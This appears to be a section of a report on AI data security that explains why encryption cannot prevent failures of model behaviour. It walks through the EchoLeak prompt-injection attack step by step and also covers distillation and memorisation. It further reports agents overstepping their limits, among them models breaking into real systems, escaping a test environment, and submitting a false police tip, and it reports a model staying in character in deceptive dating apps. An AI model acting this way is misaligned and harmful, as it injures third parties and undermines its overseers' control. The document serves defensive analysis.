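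Valsorda puts confidentiality first because attackers can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later, but thinks signatures have also become urgent. The two jobs need not compete, since software teams can change the key wrapping while purchasing staff write new hardware requirements. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports a 1 January deadline in the NSA's rules, so buyers for US national security systems have to move quickly in any case.

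Some caution about the new algorithms is reasonable. In July, Anthropic reported that its model had significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a future post-quantum signature standard. The work took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), considers the timing fortunate because AI can test the new methods while the world is still moving to them. HAWK's case supports his view, since nobody depended on it yet.

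Owners can also reduce the risk by combining an old method with a new one. The two sides agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then compute *k = Hash(k₁, k₂)*. An attacker has to break both to learn *k*.

Nobody can promise that the new standards will last either, so both the NSA and the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommend building systems whose algorithms are easy to change. An AI provider could label each wrapped DEK with the method used to wrap it. Its software could then find every DEK wrapped with a failed method and rewrap it without taking the service offline.

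### Ciphertext that somebody has already copied

Migration changes only the copies that the owner controls. If a thief copied a hospital's chats and their RSA-wrapped DEKs in 2025, the thief can unwrap those DEKs once RSA breaks, even if the hospital has since rewrapped its own DEKs, re-encrypted its data and destroyed the old KEK.

The hospital can still make some of the stolen text less useful by changing any passwords or API keys that staff pasted into their chats, but it can't change a patient's diagnosis. Storing chats for a shorter time or choosing zero data retention (ZDR) would leave less for future thieves to take, though an eavesdropper could still record prompts on the network. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic. Anyone recording the other 30 percent today may be able to read it later.

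## Failures of model behaviour that keys do not prevent

Many of the failures that have embarrassed AI companies since 2025 would have happened even with perfect encryption, because an authorised model was properly given readable data and then did the wrong thing with it. Sceptics conclude that businesses putting most of their effort into keys are working on the wrong problem. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked detailed permissions for AI agents third in importance, one place above confidential computing, which slightly supports the sceptics' view.

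### Instructions hidden in an email

A language model receives its user's request and the documents it should consult as one continuous text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from reference material. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions into an email or web page that someone's assistant may read.

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email and files to answer questions. The security firm Aim Labs found it in January 2025 and told Microsoft. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, an attack would go like this:

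1. An outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for the assistant.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something at work. Its search software retrieves the email along with the company's own documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential text into its answer, in a form that the employee's app passes to an outside server. The employee doesn't have to click anything.

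Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, so the possible loss was large. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and knew of no attack on a customer.

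Encryption gave no protection from the second step onward. Even if the company had held its own key encryption key (KEK), its key management service (KMS) would have approved the request to decrypt the files, because it came from the right service on behalf of the right employee. The connection to the outsider's server could also have been encrypted, but that would only have stopped other people from reading the stolen text.

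Researchers keep finding similar flaws. ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail, and it worked in every one of the researchers' controlled tests. In July 2026, Ayush Paul found a flaw in Claude's web tool that could expose private details Claude remembered from a user's past conversations (Willison, 2026, *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*).

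In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, the programmer Simon Willison writes that the danger arises whenever one system combines private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. The remedy is to remove one of the three, for instance by preventing an assistant that reads outside email from contacting outside servers, though this makes the assistant less useful. Reddy and Gujral also suggest keeping outsiders' emails apart from internal documents, but concede that Copilot might then ignore something relevant.

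### Training data that comes back in answers

Training adjusts a model's weights to make each next token of the training text more likely. If a passage appears often enough, the model may reproduce it word for word. Amazon's warning about fine-tuned models, mentioned earlier, concerns this effect.

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*. They took 50-token passages from books and calculated how likely each model was to continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. For 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so. To reach even odds over 50 tokens, a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6 percent on average:

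0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5

The models had memorised far less of most other books. A famous novel is quoted all over the web, so the result is weak evidence about a letter that a model saw once. A company should worry more about text repeated across its own files, such as a real customer's details that someone once typed into a template and staff have since copied 500 times.

A key protects the training file until the training software decrypts it. Training then stores some of the information in the weights, so destroying the key (crypto-shredding) does not erase that information. If a hospital destroys the key to its training records, every copy of the file becomes unreadable, but the model trained on them can still reproduce a patient's history. The hospital therefore needs to remove confidential and duplicated records before training, and test afterwards whether the model completes real records when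 given their opening words.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights. In a process called distillation, the rival sends the model a very large number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but their terms of service forbid customers from distilling those models.

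Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which an honest programmer could easily exceed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account.

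Encryption worked as intended throughout these campaigns. The weights never left Anthropic's control, and each answer travelled over an encrypted connection to the account that requested it. Encryption couldn't prevent the copying because the customers doing it could decrypt the answers. The limits on outgoing data that protect weights from theft don't help either, because the company sells answers.

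Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long argued for restricting their access to chips, so its claims about how much they gained deserve some caution. Its counts of accounts and exchanges come from its own records and are more reliable. The US government supports the main charge. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies and call distillation the core of their development strategy.

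Distillation can expose other people's data as well. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed conversations with their own users into Claude. Some of these conversations included names, email addresses and company data, and many came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. A firm that sent a prompt to one company's model may have had it copied to another company in another country, and holding the key to its own stored copy would not have prevented this.

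The agencies recommend that companies look for unusual patterns of use, share their findings with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. The last measure is the riskiest, because a company that wrongly suspects a customer would give that customer worse answers without saying so.

### False and biased answers

Models produce false statements partly because of how developers score them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the usual tests to an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 20 percent chance of guessing correctly would average 0.2 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and "I don't know" would score better.

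OpenAI reported results for two of its models, both since superseded, on a set of short factual questions. One, o4-mini, declined to answer 1 percent of the questions, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. The other, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. The first model scored slightly higher on accuracy but made almost three times as many errors.

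Bias often comes from accurate records of unfair decisions. If a bank's loan officers used to reject more applicants from one district, a model trained on their decisions will probably learn to do the same.

Authenticated encryption can assure the bank that nobody altered the records on the way to the model or the answer on the way back, but not that the answer is true or fair. Before relying on the model's answers, the bank needs to check them against the original documents to find false ones, and compare the results for different groups of applicants to find bias.

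### Paying customers with harmful aims

Encryption is designed to protect the account holder, who is sometimes the wrongdoer. Anthropic's September report describes an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised their members as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented characters, who conversed with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Users paid to keep the conversations going.

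The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange revealed the deception about money. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning, for example when a user mentioned a serious illness, but stayed in character anyway.

In such cases encryption gives the victims no protection from the first prompt onwards. Privacy options can even help the wrongdoer. Anthropic lists abuse of zero data retention (ZDR) among the methods that researchers linked to certain states used to get around its controls. Providers need identity checks on customers, models that refuse harmful requests more reliably, and the misuse monitoring discussed earlier.

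### Agents that take unwanted actions

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task. Its mistakes can therefore affect people who never used it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, groups Claude's mistakes into four categories. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

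One such failure occurred on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police first heard of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later.

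No secret was at stake on that website, so no key could have helped. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company said it was changing Claude's training and that it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

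Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than those it disclosed in July. After reviewing 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests, it found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations (Anthropic, 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). In the most serious incident, Claude obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic had wrongly told the model that it had no internet connection, and the model mostly treated what it found as part of the exercise.

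A mistaken prompt can't be the whole explanation, though. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for similar tests, with its cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, some of which affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 11 to 35 percent, but even 11 percent is far too high for an agent with access to a bank's systems.

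OpenAI's best-known case is the breach of Hugging Face described earlier. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment to reach Hugging Face's systems. The models had no permission to be there, but the credentials they collected worked for them as they would have for the rightful owners.

Encryption does not help once an agent presents a working credential. A KMS checks which identity is asking for a key and whether the policy allows it, and an agent that has misunderstood its task passes both checks. Anthropic has since added a check on the action itself. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For work on real systems, the equivalent is to require a person's approval before an agent does anything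 hard to undo. Kok Tin Gan, who heads the security firm NyxLab, similarly argues in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that companies must decide what authority agents have and "which actions require approval".

### Ten document stores

Defenders of key management can accept all of this and still argue that keys affect how much a misled model can reach. Suppose a company keeps its email, contracts, payroll and other records in ten stores of 10,000 documents each. An outsider sends an email with hidden instructions, which goes into the email store, and an employee then asks the assistant to summarise the week's messages.

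| Arrangement | What the assistant's login can decrypt | Documents within reach of the hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| One key for all ten stores | Everything | 100,000 |
| Ten keys, but one login that may use them all | Everything | 100,000 |
| Ten keys, and a login for this task that may use only the email key | Email | 10,000 |
| The same, for a task that also needs contracts | Email and contracts | 20,000 |

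The second arrangement is a common mistake. Ten keys add no protection here if the same login can use all of them, because the protection comes from separate permissions.

The saving depends on what people ask for. If 80 of every 100 tasks that read email need nothing else, 15 need one other store and 5 need all ten, then the average number of documents within reach is

(80 × 10,000 + 15 × 20,000 + 5 × 100,000) / 100 = 16,000

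That is 84 percent less than with a single key. The five broadest tasks account for almost a third of what remains, so the company could require a manager's approval for them or run them without any outside connection.

Several mistakes can undo the benefit. Ordinary software must set the permissions before the model reads anything, because if the assistant can request more access, a hidden instruction can lead it to do so. The retrieval index must also be divided, since a single index contains readable passages from all ten stores. If one server keeps data encryption keys (DEKs) in memory for many tasks, its software must prevent one task from using another task's keys.

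Ordinary file permissions could impose the same limits with one key, as long as nobody sets them wrongly. Separate keys add a second check in a different system, so a task without the right key still can't read a folder that someone has accidentally opened to the whole company. The extra check seems worth the trouble for a bank but probably not for a firm of 20 people, which would do better to get its file permissions right.

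Separate keys matter more when one service handles many customers. If an AI company's support agent uses a single key for 50 clients, a malicious message from one client could expose the data of the other 49. If each client has its own key and the agent's login changes with every case, the message could expose only the sender's data.

### Withdrawing access and tracing what happened

Permissions that expire also limit how long the damage can continue. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who stole an API key belonging to an AI company's customer and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. If the key had expired after seven days, a thief who stole it at a random moment would have had an average of three and a half days to use it, unless the thief could also steal the replacement.

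Even that may be too long. In another intrusion by the same group, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An agent that needs a credential for a ten-minute task should get one that expires soon after the task ends. Expiry would do little against a flaw like EchoLeak, which can leak the data in a single answer.

Key logs help people work out afterwards what an agent touched. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed Claude's intrusions. If every task has its own login, the KMS log shows which task requested the use of which key, and when. This could be very useful with a flaw like ShadowLeak, where the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers and might not appear in the customer's network records.

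The log can narrow the search, although it doesn't record which sentences the model read or where they went. If each of the ten stores has its own key and the log shows that only the email key was used, the company can concentrate on 10,000 documents, and it may not have to write to the people whose details are in the other nine stores. With a single key for all ten, and no other record of what the assistant opened, the company would have to assume that someone might have seen any of 100,000 documents.
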